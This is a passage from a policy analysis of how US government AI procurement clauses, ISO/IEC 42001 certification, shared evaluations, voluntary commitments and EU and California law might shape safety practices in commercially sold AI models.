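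The March draft seemed to limit this risk, because it stated that the ban on refusals did not require retraining or changes to the weights. But it didn't explain what should happen if the model itself refused a request because of its training. To avoid disputes, a developer might have trained its next shared model to refuse less, and private customers would have received that model too.

The June draft removed both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, which EPIC (2026), a privacy group, considered an improvement. Its coalition still objected to the neutrality rules. Pullin and colleagues warned that the rules could cause trouble for contractors whose AI suppliers use built-in content moderation.

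Privacy rules could also weaken safeguards. The March draft sharply limited human review of government data, and TechNet warned that this could prevent staff from investigating security problems. Many businesses would like the same privacy, so developers might offer it more widely, but they might then find it harder to spot someone using a model to plan an attack. The final clause gives hosting, support and security providers access to government data where they need it to perform the contract.

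A requirement that weakens a safeguard can spread because private customers like it, even if it makes everyone else less safe. Economists call this harm to others an external cost. A government that writes rules for its own purchases has to consider these costs as well as whether suppliers will comply.

### Could AI certificates work as LEED did?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, an organisation needs an outside auditor to check its procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting problems. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic had certificates by early 2025, before the unbiased AI order, so the order can't be why they sought certification.

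Like ISO 9001 certification, ISO/IEC 42001 certification gives buyers less information about the product than LEED certification does. Two certified developers could release models, one much more dangerous than the other. A buyer would learn that each developer had considered the risks, but not whether its model would help a criminal hack into a hospital's computers.

LEED also spread through the professionals who trained in it. AI certification could spread the same way among the banks, hospitals and small software firms that use AI, because government demand would lead auditors and consultants to train in it, and these organizations could then hire them. This would probably affect frontier developers less, because there are only a few of them and they can afford to train their own staff.

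Shared evaluations are a better way to spread technical knowledge. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released its Inspect testing software for anyone to use. If agencies paid for more tests of this kind, developers and independent testers could use them on commercial models too. Common tests also become more useful as more developers use them, because developers can compare their results.

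The March draft of the GSA clause, by contrast, classified the government's tests as its own data, which it didn't have to share. Some secrecy is justified, as the Association for Competitive Technology acknowledges, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen without improving the model in general. But an agency could publish its method and some practice questions while keeping the scoring questions secret. Private buyers could then understand a score, and small developers could prepare for the test.

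Contractors must also show that their subcontractors comply, and Wiley reports that the evidence can include the subcontractors' own statements. As with defence suppliers' self-assessments, private buyers would have little reason to rely on these statements without independent checks.

Weak private demand for some kinds of safety is another obstacle. A property developer can charge higher rent for a LEED building, but a hospital has little reason to pay more for a model that is less useful to bomb-makers. It wants protection from the mistakes and attacks that affect its own patients. Data security certificates could therefore attract private customers, while certificates for preventing wider disasters will probably need support from governments, insurers or the law.

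### Other causes of the same practices

Developers were already under pressure to test and protect their models. Seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 to test models before release and invest in protecting model weights. Sixteen companies made similar commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. These commitments were voluntary, but they were public, so breaking them could damage a company's reputation.

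Laws now require some of what government purchasing rules might. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The June 2026 executive order also promotes voluntary testing.

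The European rules are more likely than government contracts to cause company-wide changes. The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, that would be at least three times its annual government sales. A developer might also fear losing access to the European market.

Even without government pressure, a company that spends $500 million training a model has good reason to stop a rival from stealing the weights. The Business Software Alliance says that human oversight and transparency features often reflect good industry practice, customers' demands and US law at the same time, which would make it difficult to tell which design choices were a response to foreign rules. The effect of government contracts is difficult to judge for the same reason.

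This makes attribution hardest for pre-release testing and weight security, the two requirements most likely to change the AI sold to everyone. An unusual requirement is easier to trace. For example, if developers began giving every business customer a seven-day notice when a model's guardrails weaken, in nearly the same words as the GSA clause, the clause would be a plausible cause, provided no law or large private buyer had asked for the notice.
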